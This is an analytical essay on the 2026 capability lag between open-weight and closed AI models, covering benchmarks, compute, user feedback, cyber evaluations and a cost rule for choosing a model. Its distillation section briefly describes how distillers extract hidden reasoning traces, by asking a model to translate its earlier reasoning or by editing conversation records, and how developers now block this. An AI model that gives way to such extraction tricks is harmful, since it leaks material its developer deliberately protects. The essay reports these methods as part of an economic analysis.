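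CAISI combines such results with item response theory, a method that exam designers use. Each model i gets an ability θᵢ and each task j a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance of success is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. On CAISI's scale, an extra 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. V4 scored 800 points and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times V4's. On a task that V4 solved half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. For a user who needs reliable results, being eight months behind is therefore a large difference.

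A comparison of 17 benchmarks in spring 2026 found the same split between public and private tests. The researchers set score thresholds for each benchmark, usually five percentage points apart, and measured how long after the first closed model the first open model crossed each one. Open models lagged by four to six months on the nine public benchmarks and by eight to ten months on the eight private ones. Claude Opus 4.7 made most of the judgements about which data points to keep, and the researchers overruled some of them. The data are patchy, particularly for 2023 and 2024, when developers reported many of the scores themselves.

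In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used its own hacking tasks to test Z.ai's GLM-5.2. The model matched Opus 4.6, which was four months older, on 70 short tasks that each tested a particular skill. In a simulated attack on a corporate network, a chain of 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI regards the longer test as weaker evidence because it has few such simulations and cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it struggles with long tasks.

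By autumn Z.ai had released GLM-5.3. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) write in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that it can build complete software exploits by itself, as Claude Mythos Preview could five months earlier. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and had argued for limiting access to Mythos, so they have an interest in that conclusion. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a somewhat longer lag for GLM-5.3 on Epoch's cyber index.

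The lag of a single model can vary just as much depending on the measure. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 37 days after Anthropic released Fable 5, and K3 outscored it on Cloutier and colleagues' composite. Raschka's index puts K3 95 days behind. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average in a simulated network attack, while the best closed models reached step 28.5. The institutes also gave the models 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. The best closed models ran code of their choice through 20 of them on average, and K3 through none. Cloutier and colleagues themselves prefer Fable despite K3's higher score. They attribute this partly to the better tools Anthropic has built around Fable, and largely to benchmarks being an imperfect guide to real work.

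| Measured by | Date | Tests | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General index | 4 months (6 without the tie rule) |
| CAISI | May 2026 | Five fields, some private tests | 8 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Its own hacking tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, overall and hacking | 6 months overall, 4 in hacking |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Photos of half-built IKEA furniture | About 7 months |
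| Barry | October 2026 | Cyber index | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General index | 3 months |

### Tests that may be unfair to open models

Some of the extra lag on private tests may come from the companies that host open models. Testers who want to keep their questions secret will not send them to a model's developer, so they use another company that promises not to store them. These hosts sometimes serve a model with subtle bugs, or in a compressed form that makes it slightly worse, and testers may not notice and so underrate the model. This probably affects private tests most, because their testers have more reason to avoid the developer.

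Hosting cannot explain CAISI's results, though. CAISI downloaded the weights, ran them on servers it controlled, and checked the setup by reproducing DeepSeek's published score on a public science test. It still found an eight-month lag. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) used the same precaution and found GLM-5.2 well behind Opus 4.6 on PortBench, although Z.ai had placed the model between the newer Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 for coding.

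Private tests can also favour closed developers if the questions leak to them. OpenAI has had access to some of the FrontierMath problems, and the questions in the ARC reasoning tests pass through closed developers' servers whenever someone tests their models. If this exposure helped closed models, they crossed the thresholds earlier than they otherwise would have, and the lag on those benchmarks looks longer than it is.

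Testers usually give every model the same number of tokens, which ignores differences in price. A bigger allowance can raise scores substantially. In the hacking study that The Decoder described, GPT-5.3 Codex went from three-hour tasks to ten-hour ones when its allowance rose from two million tokens to ten million. One run of AISI's network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so a buyer with a fixed budget could afford many more attempts with an open model. Extra attempts help only if the model can sometimes succeed. V4 had 100 million tokens for each run and still did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a mid-sized model seven months older.

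### Is the lag shrinking?

Cloutier and colleagues make the best case that the gap is shrinking. They found that catch-up times halve from one era to the next. Open models also started the reasoning era closer behind closed models than they had started the first era. On a scale that sets an era's best result to 100, Llama 2 trailed GPT-3.5 Turbo by 35.8 points, while DeepSeek-R1 trailed o1 by 12.1. In the era of agents, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six months.

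The halving depends on measuring from the first closed model of each era. DeepSeek V3 roughly matched GPT-4o, the last leader of the first era, in about seven months, which is less than the 8.5 months open models took to match o1 in the next era. Closed developers have also been releasing leading models more often, every 120 days on average in the reasoning era and every 51 days in the era of agents. They therefore released about two leading models in the time open models took to match o1, and now release about three during the shorter lag of five to six months.

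Other evidence on the trend conflicts. AISI found that open models trailed in hacking by six to ten months from January to September 2025, and by four to seven months in mid-2026. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, citing outside data, also describes a gap that narrowed over two years, to between four and eight months. But Epoch's average lag rose from three months to four, and the comparison of 17 benchmarks found that the lag was shortest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since. Open models seem to have trailed by three to nine months since early 2025, with no trend that holds across tests.

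Extrapolations of the lag have a poor record. In June 2026, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) drew a straight line through the lag on Artificial Analysis's main index, and the line reached zero on the date in the title. On that date, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on a related index from the same company. Dborin had not really believed the projection, since the average lag across 18 separate benchmarks was flat at just under five months and much of the progress was in coding. Extrapolating from Mozilla's fit could mislead in the same way. In that fit, task length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones, so the two curves would meet in about 11 months if extended.

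### Closed models that nobody outside can test

Nearly every figure above compares open models with closed models that the public can use. Closed developers often have stronger models they have not released, so the figures understate their lead. If a developer holds each finished model for c days before releasing it, its best private model today is roughly what the public will get c days from now. An open model that is L days behind the public frontier is then L + c days behind the private one.

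Cloutier and colleagues give two examples of the delay between the end of training and release. OpenAI released GPT-4 218 days after finishing its training. Assuming Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, it released Fable 5, the public model of that class, 114 days later. Adding Raschka's 93 days puts the best open model about ten months behind the private frontier in the GPT-4 case and about seven in the Mythos case. Both delays may be unusually long. Anthropic gave selected organisations Mythos Preview in April, about two months after the assumed end of training, and counting only that delay would make the total about five months. The totals may also be slightly too high because developers keep improving a model between the end of its main training and its release.

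Open developers also hold finished models back for a while. To compare what the developers themselves have, we should subtract the open developer's delay, o, which gives L + c − o. Nobody publishes figures for o, but if it were a month, the range would be roughly four to nine months. The longer figure, L + c, still applies to everyone else, because they can't use a model that Moonshot has finished but not published.

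CAISI's July tests measure the hidden part of the gap more directly because they included Anthropic's Mythos Preview while it was still restricted. On a test of building exploits, GLM-5.2 scored 21%, GPT-5.5 41% and Mythos Preview 57%, so counting the restricted model nearly doubled the gap. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* likewise puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend on its cyber index. On PortBench, which tests rewriting software, Mythos Preview scored 80%, only slightly above the 78% of GPT-5.5, the best public model, while GLM-5.2 scored 42%.

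## Whether the closed lead will last

Closed developers will probably keep their lead for the next two or three years, but it is much harder to tell whether the lead will grow. People who expect it to grow point out that closed developers have far more computing power, are getting better at stopping others from copying their models, learn from paying users where their models fail, and can use their own strongest models for AI research. But open developers have stayed roughly three to nine months behind since early 2025, despite having far less computing power throughout.

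### Computing power

AI developers use computing power, or compute, to run experiments, train final models and run finished models for customers. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai (also called Zhipu), spent together. OpenAI spent even more.

Epoch AI asks whether a developer with a tenth of the compute can use it efficiently enough to keep up. A method that helps everyone equally leaves the tenfold difference unchanged, so only methods that give a larger benefit to the developer with less compute can close the gap.

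Poorer developers might invent better methods, but Epoch AI concludes that richer companies are more likely to find the next big improvements, as they did with reasoning models. DeepSeek reduced the memory that a model needs for long texts and developed a cheaper form of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from trial and error. Scarcity encourages such work, and a failed gamble costs less when the training run is small. But researchers need compute to find out whether an idea works at scale, and AI developers use most of their compute for experiments. Richer companies also pay better: early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for local prices.

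Poorer developers can also copy what others discover. Researchers talk to each other and change jobs, and a successful release shows everyone what is possible. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several developers had reasoning models of their own within months of OpenAI releasing o1. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used 4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train its reasoning model, R1, and guesses that OpenAI used ten times as many for o1.

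Copying has limits, though. Even a company that learned the whole recipe on release day would need perhaps three months to train its own model, and the leader would use those months to get further ahead. MiniMax and Z.ai still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, so even with copying they have to find out what works. Closed developers also copy from open ones, whose papers and weights anyone can study.

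Epoch AI thinks the remaining method, distillation, could reduce the compute needed several-fold, but it doubts that all three methods together make up for a tenfold difference.

The compute used in a model's final training run, at least, is a poor guide to its scores. Epoch AI's data include some pairs of models whose scores are surprising given their compute, though the compute figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 are speculative.

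| Model | First released | Operations used in training | Score on Epoch's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (open) | January 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 139 |
| Grok 3 (closed) | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 139 |
| Grok 4 (closed) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147 |
| GPT-5 (closed) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (open) | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 145 |

xAI used almost ninety times as much compute for Grok 3 as DeepSeek used for R1, and the two models scored the same. Epoch AI thinks the Grok models were probably inefficient for their size. Three months after GPT-5, Kimi K2 Thinking came within five points of its score with about a sixteenth of the compute. These figures leave out the compute used for experiments, where the richer companies may have a larger advantage.

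The US government has tried to keep the compute gap large by restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China. In April, Epoch AI thought these controls and China's difficulties in making its own chips could widen the gap, because American companies were building data centres that cost tens of billions of dollars each. It thought the capabilities gap was unlikely to narrow much within two or three years. Tang Jie of Z.ai has suggested that the gap between Chinese and American AI may be widening.

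By July there were signs that Chinese developers had found more compute. In *Open models recap*, Lambert and Brand say these developers had much more than when they trained their previous generation of models. They think smuggling, in which they include the use of restricted chips in countries such as Malaysia, increased substantially over the preceding six to nine months. The Chinese company Meituan also says it trained its LongCat model entirely on Chinese chips, which Brand considers very likely true. Chinese chips are especially useful for running models, which is also a large part of reinforcement learning.

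Total spending also exaggerates the difference in research. Chinese developers don't have ChatGPT's billion users to serve, so they can put a larger share of their compute into making better models. If one company has ten times the compute of another but uses half of it to serve customers, while the smaller company uses a tenth of its own, the larger company has less than six times as much left for research and training.

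A US rule from November 2026 covers Chinese companies' remote access to chips they rent abroad. Lambert (2026), in *Podcast #21*, points to a prediction in the newsletter ChinaTalk that the rule will slow China's AI. Any effect would show up only in models trained from now on, so the releases of late 2026 are not evidence against the prediction.

Open developers aren't always short of compute, however. Amazon, which has far more than Moonshot, released Ergo with open weights on 1 December. Lambert puts Ergo at about 38 on Artificial Analysis's newest index and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro in the low 40s. The gap suggests that experience of training large models also matters a good deal, though it doesn't prove that money can't get a developer to the frontier, because Amazon had shut its main AI laboratory in July.

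### Distillation

Developers first pre-train a language model to predict the next token across an enormous amount of text, then post-train it to follow instructions, reason through problems and use tools. Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates worked examples, and continues with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and software rewards successful attempts.

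Distillation is a cheap way to get the worked examples. A developer sends many questions to a stronger model, records the answers and trains its own model to reproduce them. AI companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but they object when competitors do it to them. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

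The most useful part of an answer for distillation is the reasoning trace, the text a model writes to work through a problem before it replies. Closed developers try to keep the exact trace from customers, so distillers try to trick the model into revealing it, for instance by asking it to translate its earlier reasoning into another language. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic trained student models on the output of Claude Opus 4.8. A student trained on the full traces scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8%. OpenAI found a similar advantage for exact traces in coding and defensive security work, according to *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026).

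These experiments show what a distiller loses when the traces are hidden, but not how much better the student is than one that never saw a competitor's output, which is what matters for the lag. Both companies were also arguing for their own defences.

The best available estimate, from Epoch AI, is that distillation reduces the pre-training compute a model needs several-fold, though Epoch AI calls the evidence patchy. When DeepSeek's researchers distilled R1 into Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, the resulting models reached scores that would otherwise have taken several times more pre-training compute on a test of graduate-level science questions, and roughly hundreds of times more on a mathematics test. Such large savings on one narrow test are weak evidence of general ability. Across several benchmarks, the open model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many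 tokens. Distillation was only one part of its recipe, so it accounts for at most a sixfold saving.

Getting this benefit takes little data. Epoch AI estimates that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distill R1, while MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. But the student model must be reasonably large. R1 scored 71.5% on the science questions, a student with 32 billion parameters (weights) scored 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%.

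#### Why agents are harder to copy

Much of the training for agents takes place in environments. One might contain a buggy copy of a software project, tools for editing and running the code, and hidden checks for whether the agent has fixed the bug. Developers build many environments and write prompts that give the model tasks in them. In March, Lambert argued in Interconnects that these environments and prompts had become the most important part of training, and that they are much easier to hide than a model's answers. A distiller can record how Claude fixed a particular bug but cannot download the environments in which Claude learned to fix bugs in general.

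Lambert and Brand therefore see distillation as a way to get started. The student model learns how an agent behaves in a new domain from a few thousand good traces, and then its developer has to build environments and run reinforcement learning itself. They think distillation can gain a developer a few months in one domain.

They also point out that researchers understand little about choosing a teacher. A leading open collection of reasoning examples came from QwQ-32B, a fairly small and by now old model. Many people have tried to train better students with a stronger teacher, mostly without success. And if distillation were enough, anyone could catch up with GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 by training on their output, which nobody hides, but nobody has done so. I think this is the hardest fact to explain for anyone who believes Chinese models are mainly copies.

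Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, takes the opposite view that reinforcement learning makes distillation more valuable, because a strong closed model can grade a weaker model's attempts step by step. Lambert answers that a large training run involves something like 20 to 40 million attempts, and that grading them all with a model such as Fable would be extremely expensive, slow, and perhaps no better than using one's own grader. Cost may be the weakest of these objections. If each attempt came to 50,000 tokens and the closed model cost $10 per million tokens, grading 30 million attempts would cost $15 million, which a leading developer could probably afford. Speed is a better objection, and so is secrecy, since 1.5 trillion tokens of grading requests would be hard to hide. But 许 reports that Anthropic turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic from distillers,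 so requests on that scale are plausible.

Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* grants that Chinese developers have excellent researchers and strong pre-trained models, but argues that distillation shortens the costly last stretch between a strong base model and one near the frontier. Just Security likewise holds that China's efficiency gains did not come from engineering alone. Lambert and Brand would agree with both points, since they accept that distillation gives a boost, but they dispute its size. Even "a few months" is not small when the whole lag is three to nine months. If distillation saves four months in a domain where open models trail by five, losing it would nearly double the lag.

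#### The defences of autumn 2026

Closed developers have recently made distillation much harder. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gives early evidence that new methods cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99%. Anthropic no longer lets new API accounts edit the record of a conversation with its latest models, which distillers had done to extract the models' reasoning. A second program detects and blocks extraction attempts, and customers now pay for blocked requests. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* followed in November. O'Shei reports that in OpenAI's own tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra.

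These defences may not stop all distillation, because distillers can move to whichever strong model has the weakest protection. That is why Anthropic wants other developers to follow its example. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, includes one distillation case that involved its Fable or Mythos class of models, so distillers had reached the top tier before the new measures.

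Lambert's prediction that changes to distillation will not decide the balance between open and closed models can now be tested. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was out by late October, too soon for the defences against distillation to have affected its training much. If those defences hold and open models released in mid-2027 still trail closed ones by three to nine months, Lambert was right. If the lag grows, the new chip rule could also be a cause, and its effect may be hard to separate from that of the defences.

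### Feedback from paying users

Reinforcement learning works best when the practice tasks resemble the work people want done. Users of Claude Code and Codex supply such tasks all day. When a programmer asks the agent for a change and then keeps, corrects or discards the result, the developer can see how well the agent did. In his list of bets in Interconnects, Lambert calls this the first clear technical area in which closed developers can dominate. They might also use online reinforcement learning, which means updating a model directly from its users' reactions. A better agent would then attract more users, whose feedback would improve it further.

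Open developers have a harder time learning from usage. When a customer runs an open-weight model through a host such as Fireworks, the developer never sees the traffic, so a model can process trillions of tokens a day while its developer learns very little from them.

Some open-weight developers do see part of the traffic. Moonshot and Z.ai sell their own coding subscriptions, which are in high demand. In July, Brand noticed that DeepSeek was updating a preview of its next model every day and took this as a sign of a fast feedback loop. Lambert guessed instead that DeepSeek was only uploading successive versions from the end of a training run.

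Open developers can also buy practice tasks. Chinese companies seemed to use little outside data when Lambert and Brand visited in the spring, but by July the two were hearing of new data companies in China and of developers wanting to buy. A developer that waits a few months may get the same tasks as its American competitors at a lower price. Closed developers cannot learn from everything they process, because business contracts commonly forbid training on customers' data.

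Brand's experience with Kimi K3 fits the idea that feedback matters. He found its code simpler and more readable than Codex's, but Codex found unusual cases that K3 had missed when it checked the code. A developer might well learn about such cases from the complaints of millions of users. Lambert instead suggests that Moonshot had scaled up so much that it had not finished polishing the model.

No developer has published a measurement of how much user feedback adds, so the size of this advantage is a guess. It might matter least in coding, where Lambert thinks developers can make a lot of progress with public code and clever training environments. He expects larger gaps in fields such as law and healthcare, where the material is not on the public web and developers need customers to get access to it.

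### AI that speeds up AI research

A closed developer can use many copies of its strongest model, even an unreleased one, for its own research. Epoch AI considers this a wildcard because it could widen the capability gap even if the difference in compute stayed the same. In April, Epoch judged the gains so far "maybe noticeable but not game-changing".

The best evidence since then comes from Google DeepMind and seems mixed. Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) that the company had found no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment. The News International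 then reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026) that Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind had told an interviewer that AI that helps build its successors was a major factor in the company's recent gains.

Both accounts can be true, because AI may do much of the work while the overall rate of progress stays level, if the remaining improvements are getting harder to find and progress would otherwise have slowed. More frequent releases also don't necessarily mean faster progress, because a company can release smaller improvements more often. Where the two accounts conflict, the October finding deserves more weight because it rests on an index measured over time.

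Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI came to a similar view of the other two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic. In *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness* (Lambert, 2026), he says that what they have published is not very strong evidence of imminent self-sustaining acceleration. He was most struck by OpenAI's figures showing that its researchers' spending on Codex doubled every month, though some of that growth may reflect researchers switching from ChatGPT.

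#### When faster research lengthens the lag

A speed-up at closed developers does not by itself lengthen the lag, which grows by

1 − (speed of open progress now ÷ speed of closed progress when closed models were at the level open ones have now reached)

months per month. If open developers now cover the same ground as fast as closed ones once did, the result is zero and the lag stays the same. If they cover it at half the speed, the lag grows by half a month every month.

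If closed models gain 14 points a year on an index and open models trail by four months, the gap is 4.7 points. If AI then doubles the speed of closed progress to 28 points a year, the gap a year later depends on when open developers get the same boost.

| Open developers' progress | Capability gap after a year | Lag after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles at the same time | 4.7 points | 2 months |
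| Doubles six months later | 11.7 points | 5 months |
| Does not change | 18.7 points | 8 months |

If open and closed developers both double their speed at the same time, the lag halves, because open developers cover the same distance in half the time. If open developers get the speedup half a year late, the lag ends up only a month longer than it was originally, though the capability gap more than doubles. Closed developers pull far ahead only if open developers go without the speedup for a long time.

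Open developers would fall behind if closed developers kept their best research models private for longer, if the methods those models discovered stopped leaking out, or if AI systems that do research were useful only to companies with enough compute to run the experiments. Otherwise, open developers can use the best open-weight model for their own research, a few months after closed developers had something equally good.

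### Why the gap has not widened

For most of 2026, Lambert was puzzled that closed models had not extended their lead, given how much more compute their developers have. By July he was starting to think that Chinese developers get more from each dollar they spend. He imagined a next-generation model that costs Anthropic $10 billion and Moonshot $4 billion. He could not say why. Chinese researchers may be cheaper or better trained for this kind of work, or there may be subsidies. A Moonshot engineer suggested to him that catching up costs less than pushing the frontier. Brand, who visited the Chinese laboratories with Lambert, describes teams of two or three hundred people, mostly in their mid-twenties, all working on one model with no side projects.

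Each tenfold increase in compute has tended to improve scores by a roughly similar amount, so open models should fall further behind closed ones only if the ratio of compute between them grows. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that the overall compute gap has not changed much, and that this is why the capability gap has not changed much either.

With distillation, a rough calculation gives lags within the measured range of three to nine months. Suppose the effective compute behind the best closed models, counting both extra chips and better methods, grows tenfold a year. A developer with a tenth of the compute would then be a year behind if it could copy nothing. If distillation makes its compute four times as effective, the gap shrinks to 2.5-fold, or just under five months. With the same gain from distillation, a developer with a twentieth of the compute would be a little over eight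 months behind.

The growth rate and the fourfold saving are assumptions, and cheaper researchers or copied methods could have the same effect as distillation. But if the assumptions are roughly right, distillation shortens the closed lead by about seven months, much more than Lambert estimates, and the new defences should slow the developers who rely on it.

Forecasts that open models would fall behind, including Lambert's, have a poor record, but he still expects American closed developers to draw clearly ahead. Cloutier and colleagues describe a cycle in which a closed developer jumps ahead with a new kind of model, others work out how, and the gap closes again. This history comes from a period when distillation was easy and Chinese companies could rent restricted chips abroad. Both conditions changed within about three months in autumn 2026, so it is a weaker guide to 2027 than it was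 to 2026.

### Signs of a breakaway

If closed models began to break away, the capability gap would show it before the lag did. If only closed developers speed up, the gap in points grows from the first day, but the lag stays the same for the first four months because open developers are still retracing the path that closed ones took before the speed-up. Epoch AI's average gap of 8 points in early 2026 is the more useful baseline, and a gap that stayed at twice that level through several open releases would be a strong sign of a breakaway.

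A single jump by a closed model would not show that the closed lead will last. When OpenAI released o1, open models took 8.5 months to match it. A lag that kept growing for a year or more would be stronger evidence. On Epoch AI's index, Chinese models have trailed American ones by four to 14 months since 2023, so a lag above 14 months would be the longest in that period.

Private tests would probably show a change in the closed lead earlier than public ones, which developers can train towards. Longer delays between finishing a closed model and releasing it would also matter, because they would give closed developers more time alone with their best research tools. A change in the growth of Google DeepMind's internal index, which had risen at a steady rate up to October, would matter too. The first open models trained entirely under the new distillation defences and chip rule should arrive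 in the spring or summer of 2027.

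## Which work needs the strongest model

Under premise 1, open-weight models will do most work well enough even though closed models stay ahead. A customer needs the strongest model only when a weaker one would fail noticeably more often and the extra failures would cost more than the better model does. In late 2026, this was true of long projects that draw on many documents and much of what people do with coding agents, but of little repetitive office work.

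### A rule of choice

Suppose a customer can give a task to a closed model or an open one. Let V be what a successful result is worth to the customer, p the chance that a model succeeds, and c the cost of using it for one task. The closed model pays when

V × (p_c − p_o) > c_c − c_o

The left side is the value of the closed model's extra successes, and the right side is its extra cost. If the closed model costs $2 and succeeds 90% of the time, while the open one costs $0.20 and succeeds 80% of the time, the closed model is worth buying only when a success is worth more than $1.80 / 0.10, or $18. Few companies would value a sorted invoice at $18, but many would pay far more to fix a bug that stops customers from checking out. An open model is "good enough" when a success is worth less than the threshold, so the same model can be good enough for one customer and not for another.

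The $1.80 happens to match a real price difference. The Economist's *AI labs in the US are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* (July 2026) gives the average cost of a task in one set of tests as 4 cents with DeepSeek's most capable model, 95 cents with Kimi K3 and $2.75 with Fable. Fable therefore costs $1.80 more per task than K3 and $2.71 more than DeepSeek. If Fable succeeded ten percentage points more often than either, the thresholds would be $18 for switching from K3 and about $27 for switching from DeepSeek. With a two-point advantage, they would be $90 and about $136.

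Failures also cost money. Let F be the cost of a failed task, mainly the time someone spends finding the error and repairing it. The rule becomes

(V + F) × (p_c − p_o) > c_c − c_o

Each dollar of F lowers the threshold by a dollar. If a reviewer who earns $40 an hour needs 15 minutes to deal with a failure, F is $10 and the threshold in the first example drops from $18 to $8. If the reviewer needs half an hour, F is $20, and the closed model is the better choice for any task worth giving to a model. Errors that nobody catches, such as a missed clause in a contract, can cost much more.

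Automatic checks make it practical to try the open model first. Programmers often have tests that show within seconds whether new code works, so they can call the closed model only after a failure. In the example, that costs 20 cents for every task plus $2 for the fifth of tasks that fail, or 60 cents on average. If the closed model solves half of the tasks that the open one failed, the overall success rate is 90%, the same as sending every task to the closed model at $2 each. If a person does the checking, their time can cancel the saving, because each task passed to the closed model needs a second check. Once a check costs $7, starting with the closed model is at least as cheap.

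Two attempts by the open model would be cheaper still, at 24 cents on average, and would succeed 96% of the time if the attempts were independent. They usually aren't, because a model that misreads a task once tends to misread it again.

### Easy, hard and borderline tasks

A stronger model succeeds only slightly more often than a weaker one on very easy tasks, where both succeed, and on very hard ones, where both fail. In CAISI's spring 2026 tests, GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task were about 14 times those of DeepSeek V4 Pro. The table applies that ratio to tasks of different difficulty and keeps the price difference at $1.80.

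| Open model succeeds | Closed model succeeds | Closed model is worth buying when success is worth more than |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99.9% | $194 |
| 90% | 99.2% | $20 |
| 50% | 93% | $4 |
| 10% | 61% | $4 |
| 1% | 12% | $16 |

The fixed price difference is a simplification, since harder tasks take more tokens. The last row also makes the closed model look more attractive than it is, because that model fails seven times out of eight and most customers would give such a task to a person. Still, the table shows why open models can be far behind in ability but adequate for routine work. As open models improve, a given task moves up the rows and the threshold rises from $4 to $20 to $194, so the task can shift from closed to open models.

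Mozilla describes the same pattern in terms of task length. It estimates that both open and closed models can do jobs that take a person less than eight hours, and that neither can do jobs that take more than twelve. Those limits are too sharp because they come from METR's time horizons, which measure the length of task a model completes half the time, and few customers would call that success rate adequate. But it makes sense that the benefit of a closed model would be concentrated in jobs just beyond what open models do reliably.

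Long tasks also magnify small differences in accuracy between models. If one wrong step spoils a job, a model that gets 99% of its steps right finishes a ten-step job 90% of the time, and a model that gets 98% right finishes it 82% of the time. Over 100 steps, the figures are 37% and 13%. Agents can notice and undo some of their mistakes, so the real difference is smaller, but it probably explains part of the premium people pay for the best coding agents.

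### Which tasks fall on each side

The clearest cases for open models are the ones Axios lists: routine coding, summarising, pulling data out of documents and customer service. Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, told Axios that the cheaper models can cost up to 50 times less for many routine tasks. A company can also run a few hundred past invoices through an open model and count the errors before committing to it. Such testing is much harder when each task is new. Lambert writes in Interconnects that he expects closed models to keep the varied work, partly because he finds them more robust than open models with similar benchmark scores.

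Open models match or beat closed ones on some programming tests and trail on others. In Mozilla's September comparison, Kimi K3 came first on a test in which developers vote on websites without knowing which model built them. On tasks in a command-line terminal, it scored 88.3, about level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 88.8. On a harder test of resolving real requests from software projects, it scored 81.2 and Fable 5 scored 86.6. Companies that sell the models ran most of these tests. Closed models had a much larger lead in finding several facts scattered through a million tokens of text, where Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 41%. That difference would matter to a lawyer who needs to find every mention of one obligation in a large set of contracts.

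Closed models had their widest lead in expert knowledge work among the tests that Mozilla compared. Claude Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 92 Elo points on GDPval-AA v2, which uses tasks that OpenAI collected from 44 occupations. One task asks for a one-page stage plan for a touring band, showing where every microphone and monitor goes. Graders compare two models' work without knowing which model produced it, and the results are converted to Elo ratings. A model that leads by d points should win 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) of its comparisons, so graders would prefer Fable's work about 63% of the time.

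The 63% is a preference rate, so it can't be used as a success rate in the rule for choosing a model. A client might accept either stage plan, in which case the better one adds little. Or both plans might leave out a microphone, and the client would have to fix whichever one they chose.

By late November, closed models had nearly lost their lead on this test. According to Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 1866 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 1856, each with a margin of error of about 26 points. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, from its cheaper line of models, was level with Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic had released three months earlier.

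Closed models still had a large lead on longer projects. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* tests models on 91 private tasks from four simulated projects, which each last several weeks and together involve thousands of files. It grades the spreadsheets, presentations and memos against a checklist and on the quality of their analysis and presentation. Claude Sonnet 5.5 led with 1811 points, 139 more than Kimi K3.1 Pro. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) reported that K3 was only 31 points behind Fable 5 in July. The company has changed the test since then, so the two gaps are not strictly comparable, but they show no sign of open models catching up.

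Sacra gives current prices for Anthropic's models, and Solvimon's *Kimi K3 pricing vs the frontier* (2026) gives Moonshot's.

| Model | Price per million tokens, input / output | GDPval-AA v2.1 | AA-Briefcase v1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $10 / $50 | 1767 | 1669 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | 1866 | 1796 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 / $10 | 1838 | 1811 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (open) | $2 / $10 | 1856 | 1672 |

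Kimi K3.1 Pro and Sonnet 5.5 have the same list price. If they also use similar numbers of tokens, the right side of the rule is close to zero for long projects and the left side is positive, so a customer should buy Sonnet whatever the work is worth. Their token use may differ, though. In July, K3 cost more to run on AA-Briefcase than Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and took nearly an hour per task. Fable 5.1 costs five times as much as Sonnet and scores lower on both tests, so these tests don't measure whatever its buyers are paying for.

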